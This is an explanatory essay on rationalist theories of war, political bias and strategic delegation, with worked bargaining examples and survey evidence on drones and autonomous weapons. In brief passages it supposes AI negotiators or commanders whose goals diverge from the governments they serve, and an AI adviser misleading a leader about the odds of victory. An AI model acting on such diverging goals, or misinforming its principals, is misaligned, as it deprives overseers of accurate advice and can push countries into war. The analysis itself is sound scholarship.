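# Principal-agent problems and divided actors as causes of war involving AI

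## Why costly war is a puzzle, and what the single-actor assumption hides

A principal-agent problem arises when one party acts on behalf of another and the two want different things, as can happen when a manager runs a company for its shareholders. The idea applies to war because the people who order a war seldom fight in it or pay for it. A president decides for the citizens and a general carries out the decision, and the outcome can make or ruin the career and reputation of each. Much of the formal theory of war leaves these people out and treats each country as one decision-maker. AI systems that negotiate for governments, advise them or control weapons would also influence the decision, and the same theory would leave them out too.

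### Why a settlement should beat fighting

The theory goes back to *Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1995), which starts from the fact that wars are costly and yet recur. Suppose two countries fight over a province and the war ends with a new border down the middle. They could have drawn the same border beforehand and kept the soldiers, money and towns they lost in the war. Fearon therefore calls war inefficient *ex post*, meaning judged by its result. This holds even for a victor whose gains exceeded its losses, since it would have done better to get the same gains without fighting.

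Some common explanations of war are therefore inadequate. Even if leaders expected to gain more than they lost by fighting, that does not explain the war, because a settlement could have given them the same gains with smaller losses. The absence of a world government explains why states are able to fight, but not why they would choose such a destructive way of dividing things.

Suppose countries A and B dispute a territory of size 1, and let x be the share that goes to A, so that B gets 1 − x. If they fight, A wins with probability p, and the winner takes the whole territory. Fighting costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB, in the same units as the territory. A's expected value from war is therefore p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − cA, or p − cA, and B's is 1 − p − cB.

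A does at least as well by settling as by fighting if x is at least p − cA. B does at least as well if 1 − x is at least 1 − p − cB, which means x is at most p + cB. Both sides therefore prefer any share strictly between p − cA and p + cB to war, and these shares make up the *bargaining range*. Its width is cA + cB, the total cost of the war, so a range exists whenever war costs anything.

Take two evenly matched countries, with p = 0.5 and costs of 0.1 each. War is worth 0.4 to each country. A will accept any share of at least 0.4, and B will let A have up to 0.6, so the bargaining range runs from 0.4 to 0.6. If A were far stronger, with p = 0.8, the range would run from 0.7 to 0.9. B would have to give up much more but would still prefer that to fighting. Military strength shifts the range but does not close it. Where in the range they settle depends on how they bargain. In the introductory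 version in *Applications*, a 2023 set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, A makes one demand and B either accepts it or fights. If the countries are evenly matched, A demands 0.6, the most B will accept.

Fearon needed three assumptions for this result. There must be some true probability that A would win, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Neither side can be fond of risk, i.e. prefer an even chance of all or nothing to a certain half. And the territory, or whatever else is at stake, must be divisible. None of these assumptions seems outlandish, and if they hold, rational states that go to war have missed a deal that both would have preferred.

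The usual explanations for why two sides fail to reach a deal they would both prefer to war are the three that Fearon thought logically tenable. With *private information*, each side knows its own strength and resolve better than the other does and has reason to exaggerate them, so the two may fail to find a deal that both would accept. With a *commitment problem*, such a deal exists, but at least one side would later have an incentive to break it. For example, a rising power cannot credibly promise not to demand more once it is stronger. With *indivisible stakes*, the issue can be settled in only a few ways, and none of them is a deal that both sides would prefer to war.

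Fearon put little weight on the last of these, since states can usually add money or other issues to a bargain. His example of an apparent exception is the dispute that set off the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, over which prince should have the Spanish throne. Two candidates could in principle have taken turns, but Fearon argues that nobody proposed this because alternating kings would have been unworkable at home. On this account, the throne was indivisible because of people inside the countries concerned, whom his bargaining model leaves out.

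### A decision-maker with something to gain

The algebra includes only two parties because it treats each country as a *unitary actor*, meaning a single decision-maker with a single set of interests. Fearon distinguished three answers to the puzzle of war: leaders are irrational, leaders enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens bear the costs, or even rational leaders who weigh the costs may end up fighting. He addressed only the third. In a footnote, he called mechanisms of the second kind "very important empirically" and conceded that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would be a more accurate name for his subject. He left those mechanisms out to keep his question manageable, so their omission is not evidence that they are rare.

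Dropping the single-actor assumption requires two more terms. The *principal* is the party on whose behalf someone decides, and the *agent* is the party who makes the decision or carries it out. *Principal-Agent Problems*, a page on the teaching website Game Theory 101, counts a country's leader as an agent of its citizens. An *agency problem* exists when the agent's interests differ from the principal's and the principal cannot fully correct for the difference. According to the same page, principals should worry most when preferences diverge, nobody can monitor the agent effectively, and no future reward or penalty constrains the agent. Decisions about war often meet all three conditions. Much of the relevant intelligence is secret, and a leader near the end of a final term has no election to fear.

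Now suppose A's leader values the territory exactly as A's citizens do and counts the country's costs in full, but also receives a private benefit v if there is a war, such as glory, a share of the spoils, or an excuse to lock up the opposition. War is worth p − cA + v to her, and she will refuse any smaller share. B will still concede at most p + cB. A settlement is possible only if p − cA + v is no greater than p + cB, which simplifies to v being no greater than cA + cB. If each side's costs are 0.1, no settlement is possible once v exceeds 0.2.

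| Private benefit v | Least that A's leader accepts | Most that B concedes | Settlements left |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 (a private cost) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 only |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | none |

At v = 0.3 the two sides fight. Each country expects 0.4 from the war, less than the 0.5 it would get from an even split. But war is worth 0.7 to the leader, and B could rationally offer her at most 0.6. Fearon allowed one exception to his puzzle, for states that enjoy fighting for its own sake, and a leader with a large enough v behaves like such a state even if nobody else in the country enjoys it. Game Theory 101's *Bargaining and Leaders* states the general result in words: a leader's personal stakes act as a change in the cost of war, and a large enough personal benefit eliminates the bargaining range.

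In the intermediate rows, once v exceeds 0.1, the private benefit is larger than A's entire cost of war, and the leader would rather fight than accept the even split that matches her country's strength. War is still avoidable, because B wants to avoid its own costs and can offer her a larger share. A leader's private benefit therefore leads to war only if it exceeds the two countries' combined costs, so a smaller benefit is enough when those costs are low. If fighting cost each side only 0.02, a private benefit of 0.05 would eliminate the bargaining range. Even a benefit too small to eliminate the range narrows it, and Fearon observed, when discussing first-strike advantages, that a narrow range probably makes problems of private information harder to solve.

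None of this depends on secrecy or broken promises. Suppose that everyone knows p, both costs and v, that the territory can be divided as finely as one likes, and that a court could enforce any treaty the parties signed. If v = 0.3, there is still no treaty that both A's leader and B would sign, so the court would have nothing to enforce. In *The Reasons for Wars*, the economists Jackson and Morelli (2009) added agency problems to Fearon's list as a separate cause. They argue that leaders whose interests differ from their country's can produce war whether or not binding agreements are available. They also added bargaining among three or more parties, where some coalition can upset every proposed deal. In Wiblin and Harris (2022), *Chris Blattman on the five reasons wars happen*, Blattman, another scholar of conflict, also lists leaders who bear few of the costs of war, alongside uncertainty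 and commitment problems. The agreement between these lists does not show how often each cause has led to war.

If a leader's private benefit leads to war, we still have to explain why the citizens don't pay her to settle. At a settlement of 0.6, A's citizens are 0.2 better off than they would be by fighting, and a reward worth a little over 0.1 to the leader would get her to sign. Jackson and Morelli acknowledge in a footnote that a sort of contracting failure between leader and citizens underlies the war, and that it may itself be a commitment problem. They add that citizens may want a leader more hawkish than themselves because she gets better terms. The leader's private benefit is still worth treating as a separate cause of war because the remedies differ. Inspectors and hotlines help with private information, and outside guarantors help with commitments between states, but only institutions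 inside the country, such as courts, elections or a legislature with a say over war, can address a leader's private benefit. The course of the war is likely to differ too. Jackson and Morelli point out that a war caused by uncertainty about strength can end once fighting has revealed who is stronger. A war caused by the leader's private benefit has no such stopping point, at least while the benefit lasts.

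An agency problem can also make war less likely. If war threatens the leader with a loss that the citizens do not share, such as losing her office, then v is negative. In the first row of the table, v is −0.1 and the bargaining range widens to 0.3 to 0.6. Game Theory 101 calls this case "peace through instability". The citizens may not be well served, because the leader would now accept as little as 0.3 when they could expect 0.4 from fighting. A principal can thus suffer from an agent who is too reluctant to fight or too eager, and the effect on peace depends on the sign of v.

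### Three places where AI enters

Writing on AI and war has largely adopted Fearon's framework, including the assumption that each side is a single actor. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein treats AI and humanity as two parties bargaining over resources and asks whether they would fail to agree. He intends his analysis to cover one superintelligent agent, a swarm of identical weaker agents, or a union of different AIs, because he thinks the structure of the agents matters less than the structure of the game. He leaves out leaders' motives and the influence of special interests because, he says, we can do little to speculate about them in the future. That is a fair reason not to forecast a particular leader's motives, but a weaker reason to leave out this whole class of causes, since we can ask, without knowing anyone's character, who would bear the costs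 of a war and who would decide whether to fight it.

The omission matters more for AI than it might seem. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, whose taxonomy of conflict between advanced AI systems builds on Fearon's, mentions a reason for optimism: such systems may be much better than people at proving what they know and committing to their promises, for instance by letting the other side inspect copies of them. Clifton has doubts about how far this would go. But even if these abilities eliminated private information and commitment problems between the two sides, a decision-maker who will accept no less than 0.7 would still face a counterpart who will concede no more than 0.6.

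AI can enter the picture in three different places, and the place determines what can go wrong.

The first is the AI system that acts for a human principal, whether it bargains on a government's behalf or controls forces in the field. DiGiovanni and Clifton discuss this case in *Sufficient Conditions for Cooperation Between Rational Agents*, where they refer to AIs "making decisions for humans". Here the AI is the agent, and v stands for anything in its goals that makes fighting worth more to it than to the people it serves, which need not be a desire for glory. Clifton conjectures, by analogy with evolution, that training which selects the systems that do best relative to their opponents could favour a willingness to give up something in order to harm the other side. The human principal is often an agent too. When an AI serves a president, the president in turn acts for the citizens, and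 interests can differ at each step.

An AI system can also advise a government and leave the decision to people, but the leader's estimate of p may come largely from that advice. Suppose the two sides are evenly matched again and A's leader has no private benefit from war. If the adviser persuades her that A's chance of winning is 0.75 when it is really 0.5, she will think war is worth 0.65 to her country and turn down B's offer of 0.6. In this example, an error of more than 0.2 in the estimate closes the range, just as a private benefit of more than 0.2 does. But this leader is loyal and would change her mind if she knew the truth.

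Finally, an AI system may be a *composite agent*, which acts as one party towards others but is made up of parts with separate goals or information. Goldstein's union of non-identical AIs would be one. Governments are composite agents too. Jackson and Morelli note that a country of individually rational people can still make inconsistent choices. A majority of a cabinet may prefer a truce to fighting on, another majority may prefer fighting on to giving up a port, and a third may prefer giving up the port to the truce. Whatever the other side offers, some majority would prefer something else, so it is unclear what an agreement with that cabinet would consist of.

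The mechanisms that can cause war in these ways differ in who diverges from whom. A leader who benefits from war diverges from the citizens who bear its losses, and a company with interests abroad may diverge from both. A leader who fears removal may agree with the citizens about which outcomes are good but disagree about which risks are worth taking, if a poor peace would remove her from office as surely as a defeat would. Citizens who choose a hawk to bargain for them create the divergence on purpose. A biased adviser diverges from the person who takes the advice. In a composite agent, the parts diverge from one another, and there may be no single set of interests that a part could betray. An AI system can also pass on a divergence that it did not create. If it faithfully serves a president whose private benefit from war is 0.3, it will turn down an offer of 0.6, as the president would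 have done.

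## Leaders who gain from war but bear little of its cost

Even a leader with no love of glory has a private stake in war if she would receive a larger share of what victory brings than of what the war puts at risk. Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 that a ruler who goes to war gives up none of the pleasures of his table, his hunting or his country houses, so he may start one for trivial reasons (quoted in Davis, *War as a Redistributive Problem*). Jackson and Morelli's *Political Bias and War* (2007) turns this idea into a model that we can use to work out how unequal the two shares must be before peace becomes impossible.

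### The leader's share of gains and losses

Two countries each have wealth w. If they fight, the leader's country wins with probability p. War destroys a fraction C of each country's wealth, and the winner also takes a fraction G of the loser's wealth. Both sides know all these numbers.

In each country, one person or group decides whether to go to war. This decision-maker could be a monarch, a president, the middle member of a ruling clique or the median voter. She holds a share a of her country's wealth and would receive a share a′ of any spoils. Her *political bias*, B, is a′ divided by a. If B is 1, she is unbiased and weighs gains against losses as her country would. If B is above 1, she favours war more than her country does.

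Her expected gain from war is a′ × p × G × w(other). Her expected loss is a × [C + (1 − p) × G] × w(own), since the fighting destroys C in any case and the enemy takes G if it wins. Dividing both by a gives the condition under which she wants war:

B × p × G × w(other) > [C + (1 − p) × G] × w(own)

Suppose each country has wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning, C is 0.1 and G is 0.4. The left side is 20B and the right side is 30, so the leader wants war only if her bias, B, exceeds 1.5. Her country expects to gain 20 and lose 30. But if she holds a tenth of its wealth and would take a fifth of the spoils, she expects to gain 4 and lose only 3.

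A leader's bias depends only on the ratio of his share of the spoils to his share of the country. A dictator who owns half the country and would take half the spoils is unbiased (a ratio of 1), however greedy he is. A general who owns a thousandth of the country and would gain a hundredth of the spoils has a bias of 10. Jackson and Morelli count power and personal recognition as spoils, as well as money, and they note that bias can fall below 1.

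Bias can also lead a weak country to attack a strong one. If p were 0.3 in the example, a leader would want war once her bias exceeded about 3.2, even though she expected a 70 percent chance of losing.

### When payments between countries keep the peace

A leader who wants war may still agree not to fight in exchange for money or other benefits. Jackson and Morelli's examples include territory, trade concessions and even the replacement of a minister.

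If both leaders are unbiased, there is always a payment that makes both prefer peace, for the same reason that a bargaining range exists whenever war is costly. Take a poor country with wealth of 1 and a rich one with 10, an even chance of victory, C of 0.1 and G of 0.2. The poor country expects to gain 1 and lose 0.2, so it wants war and needs at least 0.8 to refrain. The rich country expects to gain 0.1 and lose 2, so it will pay up to 1.9 to avoid war. The difference, 1.1, is the wealth that the war would destroy. As long as something enforces the treaty, such as an international body or the recipient's concern for its reputation, two unbiased leaders never fight, a result Jackson and Morelli call *unbiased peace*.

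A biased leader needs a larger payment to keep the peace because she counts only her own small share of the losses. In the example with equal wealth of 100, a leader with bias B needs at least 20 − 30/B, which is 5 if her bias is 2 and 10 if it is 3. Her unbiased neighbour expects a war to leave him 10 worse off, so he will pay at most 10 to avoid one. If her bias exceeds 3, she needs more than he will pay, and no payment prevents the war.

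If the first leader's bias is between 1.5 and 3, he can extort payments from his neighbour, and Jackson and Morelli suggest that some readings of North Korea's behaviour fit this pattern. Citizens might even choose a biased leader to get these payments. But peace is harder to buy when the leader of the paying country is also biased. If her bias is 1.25, she will pay at most 5, and war follows once the first leader's bias exceeds 2. If both biases exceed 1.5, both leaders want war and neither will offer a payment to avoid it.

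All of this assumes an enforceable treaty. Without one, the recipient can take the payment and attack anyway. The payment leaves the target with less to seize and gives the recipient more to lose, but it may also make the recipient stronger. In one of Jackson and Morelli's examples, the recipient attacks after a payment of 10, which raises its chance of winning from a half to three quarters, but stays at peace after a payment of 8, which barely changes the odds.

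Even unbiased leaders can fight under these conditions. After receiving 1.9 from its rich neighbour, the poor country would still gain by attacking. It would need about 2.7 to prefer peace, and the rich country would rather fight than pay that much. If each country's chance of winning equals its share of their combined wealth, however, an unbiased leader never wants war, so the countries need no treaty to keep the peace.

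### Does bias explain peace between democracies?

Democracies have rarely fought one another, a pattern known as the *democratic peace*. Jackson and Morelli offer a new explanation. If democratic leaders tend to be less biased than dictators, two democracies will usually find a payment that both prefer to war. Wars between democracies and dictatorships can still happen, because one heavily biased leader is enough to cause a war. The explanation also fits the observation that democracies tend to win such wars, since a biased leader will fight at worse odds than an unbiased one.

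The weak point is Jackson and Morelli's assumption that democracy goes with low bias, since they do not measure the bias of any government. They suggest that later researchers could estimate it from political data. Until someone does, their account is one of several that fit the same pattern, alongside explanations based on shared norms, checks and balances, and the number of supporters a leader must keep satisfied. They also concede that their model cannot explain why democracies seem more likely to start wars against autocracies than the reverse.

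An elected leader can still be biased, because the median voter can be biased if other people's children do the fighting and a later generation pays the debt. Jackson and Morelli accept that two sufficiently biased democracies could fight each other, and they describe the absence of bias, rather than democracy, as the key to peace. That seems right, and it means that a democracy could lose its protection against war without any change to its constitution if its voters became insulated from war's effects.

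### Why the losers at home do not pay for peace

The objection that citizens could pay their leader to settle applies to this model too, and the payment need not be large. Suppose a leader holds a tenth of her country's wealth and would take four tenths of the spoils, so that her bias is 4. In the example with wealth of 100, she expects a net gain of 5 from war, so she refuses the neighbour's offer of 10, of which she would receive 4. Her fellow citizens expect to lose 15 in the war and would gain 6 from the neighbour's offer. They could change her mind by paying her a little over 1.

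Jackson and Morelli left such payments out of their model. They concede that nobody would fight if everyone involved could make payments and keep promises, so war requires some imperfection in the bargaining. Davis centres his analysis on this objection. He argues that if nothing obstructed payments inside the country, a government would choose a peaceful settlement even if it cared ten or a thousand times more about those who profit from war than about those who suffer from it. Peace leaves more to divide, and the government would pass some of the surplus to its favourites.

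In his model, one group initially receives the proceeds of war and the other the proceeds of peace. The government can tax either group to compensate the other, but some of the money is lost in the transfer. He calls these losses *redistributive frictions*. They include the waste and expense of taxation, and also political embarrassment, since a government can hardly tax soldiers in peacetime to compensate arms manufacturers for the lack of a war.

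In his numerical example, war gives the country an even chance of 8 or 2 and costs it 1 either way, so its expected payoff is 4. A settlement would give it 6. The government gives those who gain from war three times the weight of those who gain from peace. It chooses war if only 30 per cent of what it takes from those who gain from peace reaches those who gain from war, while 90 per cent of a transfer the other way arrives. If a third arrived instead of 30 per cent, it would choose peace. Losses in transfer therefore have to be severe before they can cause a war by themselves.

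Davis finds that leakage leads to war only if the government also favours the beneficiaries of war, or finds it easier to extract money from them than from the beneficiaries of peace. But much smaller frictions matter if the government does not know how harmful the other side would find a war. The less the government can compensate its favourites in peacetime, the more it demands and the more often the other side refuses.

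Davis uses the American Revolution as one illustration. Britain's trade laws cost the colonies only about 0.6 per cent of their income, but the losses fell heavily on merchants and tobacco planters, who had unusual political influence. The colonies had few taxes or spending programmes through which anyone could have compensated these groups. Davis describes his cases as far from conclusive, and this one shows only that the conditions in his explanation were present.

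Compensating a leader for keeping the peace can be hard even when nothing leaks. If the reward comes later, she has to trust citizens who will have no reason to deliver it once the danger has passed. If she wants a military victory, nobody can give her one without a war. The objection therefore doesn't refute Jackson and Morelli, but it does mean that explaining a particular war takes more than showing that a president's friends would profit from an invasion. We also need to know why compensating them was harder than fighting.

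### Popularity as a private gain

Citizens themselves may reward a leader with higher approval for rejecting a compromise. Gottfried and Trager tested this on 2,500 American adults in *A Preference for War* (2016). Respondents read about a dispute between the United States and Russia over a resource-rich part of the Arctic, with the ending assigned at random. Some read about one of eleven peaceful divisions, which gave the United States anything from none to all of the territory in steps of 10 per cent. Others read about a war that killed about 1,500 soldiers on each side and gave one country the whole territory. The Russian leader either threatened to settle the matter on the battlefield or called for negotiations.

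Approval of the president rose from 29 per cent when the United States got nothing to 80 per cent at an even split, then fell to 66 per cent as its share grew further. Going from 30 to 50 per cent of the territory raised approval much more than going from nothing to 30. Fearon's argument that a settlement always exists assumes that neither side is fond of risk, but a president who cares about approval and whose country is too weak to get half would have reason to gamble on getting more.

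Hostile language made compromise less attractive. When the Russian leader had threatened force, approval after a victorious war was 18 points higher, and approval of settlements that gave the United States less than half was lower. Gottfried and Trager see a similar concern in the Cuban Missile Crisis, when Kennedy was willing to remove American missiles from Turkey if the Soviets kept the trade secret.

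The experiment is also partly reassuring, because voters punished a president for taking more than half of the land, which reduces the incentive to take more. But the crisis was imaginary and neither side had a prior claim to the land, so even splits may matter less where people believe that the land is historically theirs.

A popular war does not always involve an agency problem. If citizens would rather fight than accept an unfair division, and they know that they are the ones who will die, a leader who fights is representing them. The problem arises when the people who approve of the war don't bear its risks.

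### Cheap wars and insulated leaders

Weapons without crews make that situation more common, because they let a country fight with fewer of its own people in danger. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation submitted in 2023, uses game theory to model two major powers in confrontation over a third country. It finds that autonomous weapons may make war more likely by improving the prospects of success, lowering the economic cost or raising the political benefits of fighting, though none of these effects is certain. The three effects correspond roughly to p, C and B in Jackson and Morelli's model, where they have very different consequences.

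Better prospects of winning mainly change the terms of a settlement. If robots raised one side's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.7 in the example with equal wealth, even its unbiased leader would want war unless she received a payment of at least 6. The other side would pay up to 26 to avoid war.

A lower cost of war, C, is more worrying, but only when a leader is biased. If robots cut C from 0.1 to 0.05 for both countries, the bias at which a leader wants war drops from 1.5 to 1.25. An unbiased neighbour now expects to lose only 5 in a war and will pay no more than that to avoid one.

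| Leader's bias B | Payment she needs if C = 0.1 (neighbour offers up to 10) | Payment she needs if C = 0.05 (neighbour offers up to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none |
| 1.5 | none | 3.3 |
| 2 | 5 | 7.5: war |
| 3 | 10 | 11.7: war |
| 4 | 12.5: war | 13.8: war |

The bias at which no payment can prevent war falls from 3 to about 1.7. If only the leader's own side has the robots, it falls to 2.5, because the neighbour still fears the war and will pay more to avoid it. Two unbiased leaders still settle, however low C is. But a lower C leaves less margin to offset a leader's bias, and as C approaches zero, almost any bias is enough for war.

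Robots raise B itself when they spare the decision-maker a cost that somebody still bears. When soldiers die, voters hear about it and may punish the leader. Peter Singer, a writer on military robotics quoted in The American Prospect, argued that politicians who can avoid "the political consequences of the condolence letter" no longer treat war as seriously. Replacing soldiers with machines lowers the country's total cost, but voters may scarcely notice the costs that remain, such as debt, foreign civilian deaths or retaliation against a distant base.

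How far this can go depends on which losses the leader escapes. Suppose that, with C at 0.1, she bears none of the cost of fighting but still shares equally in victory and defeat. Her expected gain and expected loss are both 20, so she is indifferent between war and peace. She has less reason to avoid war than if she bore the cost of fighting, but no reason to prefer it. She would demand a payment to stay at peace only if she also received an extra reward for winning or was protected from the consequences of losing. Remote strikes against an enemy who cannot hit back may provide that protection.

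Leaders who bear little of a war's cost are more dangerous when the two sides are uncertain about each other's strength. *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining* (Liu, 2021) models bias as the fraction of a citizen's war costs that the leader bears. For a mediator to be able to guarantee peace between two sides that each know their own strength better than the other's, the prize must be at least as large as the sum of what the sides would expect from war if each were as strong as it could possibly be. Suppose that two leaders, who decide alone, dispute a territory of size 1, and that each, at its strongest, would expect to win with probability 0.55. If each bears a cost of 0.1, they expect 0.45 apiece, or 0.9 together, and peace is possible. If each bears only a quarter of that cost, they expect 1.05 together, and no mediator can satisfy both.

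### Experiments on uncrewed weapons and support for force

Whether robots insulate leaders from the consequences of war depends partly on how voters respond to their use, and the newest evidence is less alarming than Singer's argument. A RAND study presented the Russian public with one scenario and found that robotic technology had no significant effect on support for a military intervention, while moral arguments had the largest effect.

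Voters also seem to care about foreign civilians, whom robots do not protect. In *Too Brutal for War* (2026), Allison, Herzog and Sukin showed Americans hypothetical strikes that randomly varied in expected civilian casualties, effectiveness and weapon type. Civilian casualties influenced support most. According to a summary by the Peace Research Center Prague, *What makes a weapon too horrific to use?*, respondents preferred strikes that killed fewer civilians even when the mission was less likely to succeed. A leader who uses robots may therefore still lose political support over deaths abroad, if voters learn about them.

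In survey experiments in Italy, Poland and Germany, Alparone and colleagues (*Comparative Public Attitudes about Drone Strikes*, 2025) found that removing the physical risk to soldiers did not significantly change support for drone strikes compared with traditional operations. If that holds more widely, robots do little to raise B through public opinion.

Earlier American research had pointed the other way. Critics had long warned that drones would make leaders too willing to authorise wars, and Walsh and Schulzke tested these largely anecdotal arguments in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*. Studies of this kind found that weapons which eliminate the risk of military casualties increase popular support for fighting. But McDonald and Walsh (2020) argue in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* that the effect may be overstated. Leaders may choose drones for conflicts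 in which ground troops would face unusual danger, so survey respondents who read about drones may picture a different conflict from those who read about infantry. The comparison then mixes the effect of the weapon with the effect of the imagined war. To deal with this problem, McDonald and Walsh repeated and extended Walsh and Schulzke's design in three survey experiments.

The conflicting results may also reflect differences in the respondents and the scenarios they read. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, published by the Peace Research Center Prague in 2026, notes that existing experiments on autonomous weapons used almost only American respondents and often described the targets as terrorists, which may inflate approval.

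The people who order strikes may react differently from voters. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) used a survey experiment and wargames with national security professionals. He finds that drones make it easier to start a confrontation but help limit its escalation. One reason is that a government that loses a drone has no dead pilot to avenge. About 100 countries have access to military drones, according to MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* (2025), an article about his later book. Lin-Greenberg argues there that drones change the most in crises below the threshold of war, where they let states do things they otherwise would not.

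His findings are the best reason both to take the insulation argument seriously and to doubt its usual conclusion that insulated leaders start more wars. In Jackson and Morelli's model, a leader chooses once between war and peace. A real leader with drones can use limited force, see what happens and stop, so drones could lead to more clashes without more wars. That restraint depends on losing only machines, and it would weaken if a strike killed people on the other side.

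None of these experiments directly measures whether a leader turns down a settlement that she would have accepted without the robots, which is the outcome the theory concerns. More support for a strike means that she would face less opposition if she refused the settlement, but she might still accept it.

### Putting costs back on the decision-maker

The obvious way to reduce a leader's bias is to change her shares of war's gains and costs. A law that halved her take of the spoils would reduce a bias of 4 to 2, and with C at 0.1 the neighbour could then buy peace for 5. Taxes on war profits work in this way when they fall on the people who decide whether to fight. But Davis finds that such taxes can also make war easier, if the government uses the revenue to compensate those who suffer from the war and so buys off their opposition. He reads the steep taxes on high incomes and war profits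 in the First World War partly as a bargain of this sort, which helped to sustain support for the fighting.

Conscription can expose more voters and their families to the dangers of war, though it leaves a president as safe as before. Davis recounts that Charles Rangel, a member of the US Congress, called for a return of the draft because the privileged Americans who influence decisions about war were largely absent from the ranks. A draft also has less effect as machines take over the fighting, because the country needs to conscript fewer people.

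Paying for wars through current taxes is a restraint that automation would weaken less. The United States financed much of the Iraq War by borrowing, which moved the cost to future taxpayers who had no vote. A war tax would make current voters bear the financial cost of a war, but not the deaths it causes. If robots made a war cheap, the tax would be small even if the war killed many foreigners.

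Requiring a legislature's consent gives a say to people who may not share the leader's private gains from war. The US Constitution makes the president commander-in-chief but gives Congress the power to declare war, and Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Military Robotics Might Enable Conflict While Reducing Costs* (2019) credits such legal requirements with making the decision to go to war difficult for most of American history. But legislators answer to the same voters as the president. If robots have shielded those voters from the burdens of war, Congress may share the bias toward war that its vote was supposed to check.

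A country can also overcorrect, since a leader whose bias is below 1 may pay more for peace than her citizens would, as Jackson and Morelli note. And a country can reform only its own leader. If the other country's leader has a bias of 3, an unbiased leader has to pay 10 to keep the peace, which is as much as her country expected to lose in the war. If his bias is 4, war breaks out even though she is unbiased.

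## Choosing a hawkish agent to bargain on one's behalf

An unbiased leader has to make concessions to keep the peace with a leader who is biased toward war, so citizens may do better with a biased leader of their own. Choosing one is an example of *strategic delegation*, which means choosing an agent whose preferences differ from one's own in order to change how the other side behaves. This benefits the citizens as long as the other side gives way.

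### Why a tougher agent can get better terms

Within the bargaining range, each side concedes only when it believes that the other will not. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) therefore argued that a negotiator can gain by making her own concessions impossible. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would cost him more than $21,000 in total, so the seller must take $16,000 or lose the sale.

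An agent can commit the principal, as the bet does, in two ways. The principal can give the agent instructions that she cannot change and that the other side can see, as when a board authorises $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. Or the principal can hand the negotiation to someone with different incentives. In Schelling's example, a motor insurance company's threat to sue is more convincing than a private citizen's, because the company has to carry out its threats to protect its reputation in later cases. A hawkish leader is the second kind of agent, since she would rather fight than accept poor terms.

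Appointing a hawk does not always help, however. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) models company owners who set pay terms for their managers that rival managers can see. Owners who care only about profit will then almost never reward profit alone. If the firms compete by choosing how much to produce, each owner gives its manager an extra reward for selling more, because a rival that faces an aggressive seller produces less. If they compete on price, owners do the reverse, because a rival answers price cuts with cuts of its own. By analogy, a hawk helps a country if its opponent responds by backing down, and hurts it if the opponent becomes more aggressive.

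Both sides can also delegate at once. Jones (1989), in *Have your lawyer call my lawyer*, modelled two parties who each pick a negotiator before bargaining begins. In a leading case, both choose someone whose tastes differ from their own, unless the two parties have identical tastes. One party may gain at the other's expense, but often both end up worse off than if they had represented themselves. The negotiators in Jones's model don't change which deals are available or what happens if bargaining fails, whereas a leader's bias in Jackson and Morelli's model of war changes both.

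### Two countries choose their leaders

The two countries again each have wealth of 100, an even chance of winning, C of 0.1 and G of 0.4. The citizens are unbiased but can pick a leader with a bias of 1 or 2. A leader with a bias of 2 gets a payment of 5 from an unbiased neighbour, but two such leaders fight, which costs each country 10 on average.

| | Country 2 picks bias 1 | Country 2 picks bias 2 |
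|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 picks bias 1** | 0 each | Country 1: −5, Country 2: +5 |
| **Country 1 picks bias 2** | Country 1: +5, Country 2: −5 | War: −10 each |

A country does better with a hawk if the other country has an unbiased leader (gaining 5 rather than 0), but better with an unbiased leader if the other country has a hawk (losing 5 rather than 10). Game theorists call this Hawk-Dove, or Chicken. It has two stable outcomes, each with one hawk and no war, but each country prefers to be the one with the hawk.

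In a third equilibrium, the countries choose at the same time and each picks at random. Let q be the probability that the other country picks a hawk. Picking a hawk then yields 5(1 − q) − 10q on average, or 5 − 15q, and picking an unbiased leader yields −5q. These are equal when q = 0.5, so each country picks a hawk half the time, war breaks out a quarter of the time, and each country expects to lose 2.5. If both could have promised to pick unbiased leaders, neither would have lost anything. These figures come from applying Jackson and Morelli's formulas to biases of 1 and 2, and Jackson and Morelli do not give them themselves.

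More demanding hawks make war more frequent. If a hawk can extract a payment of t, then by the same calculation each country picks a hawk with probability q = t/10. A leader with a bias of 2.5 extracts 8, so each country would pick her 80 per cent of the time and war would break out 64 per cent of the time.

Jackson and Morelli's own example uses biases of 1 and 3. A leader with a bias of 3 demands 10, which is also what an unbiased neighbour would lose by fighting. A country that faces this hawk loses 10 whether it pays or fights. Jackson and Morelli describe one hawk and one unbiased leader as the only kind of equilibrium without randomisation, but this tie makes two hawks an equilibrium as well, since neither country would gain by switching. With a bias of 2, the tie disappears, and a country that faces a hawk prefers to pay.

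If countries can choose leaders with any bias, an equilibrium without war always exists. Jackson and Morelli prove that in every such equilibrium at least one leader is biased towards war and neither is biased against it. With the numbers above, there are also equilibria with war. If each country expects the other's leader to demand more than it would ever pay, it expects war whichever leader it picks, so it loses nothing by picking an extreme hawk. Jackson and Morelli consider these equilibria less reasonable, because a country that picks an extreme hawk gives up payments it would have received if the other side's leader turned out to be milder. If one country chooses first, it picks a leader with the highest bias at which the other country will still pay.

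### When the hawk has to fight

In these examples, everyone knows in advance what a war would be worth. Citizens who elect a leader for several years do not know this, and a leader whose demands suit current circumstances may demand too much if circumstances change.

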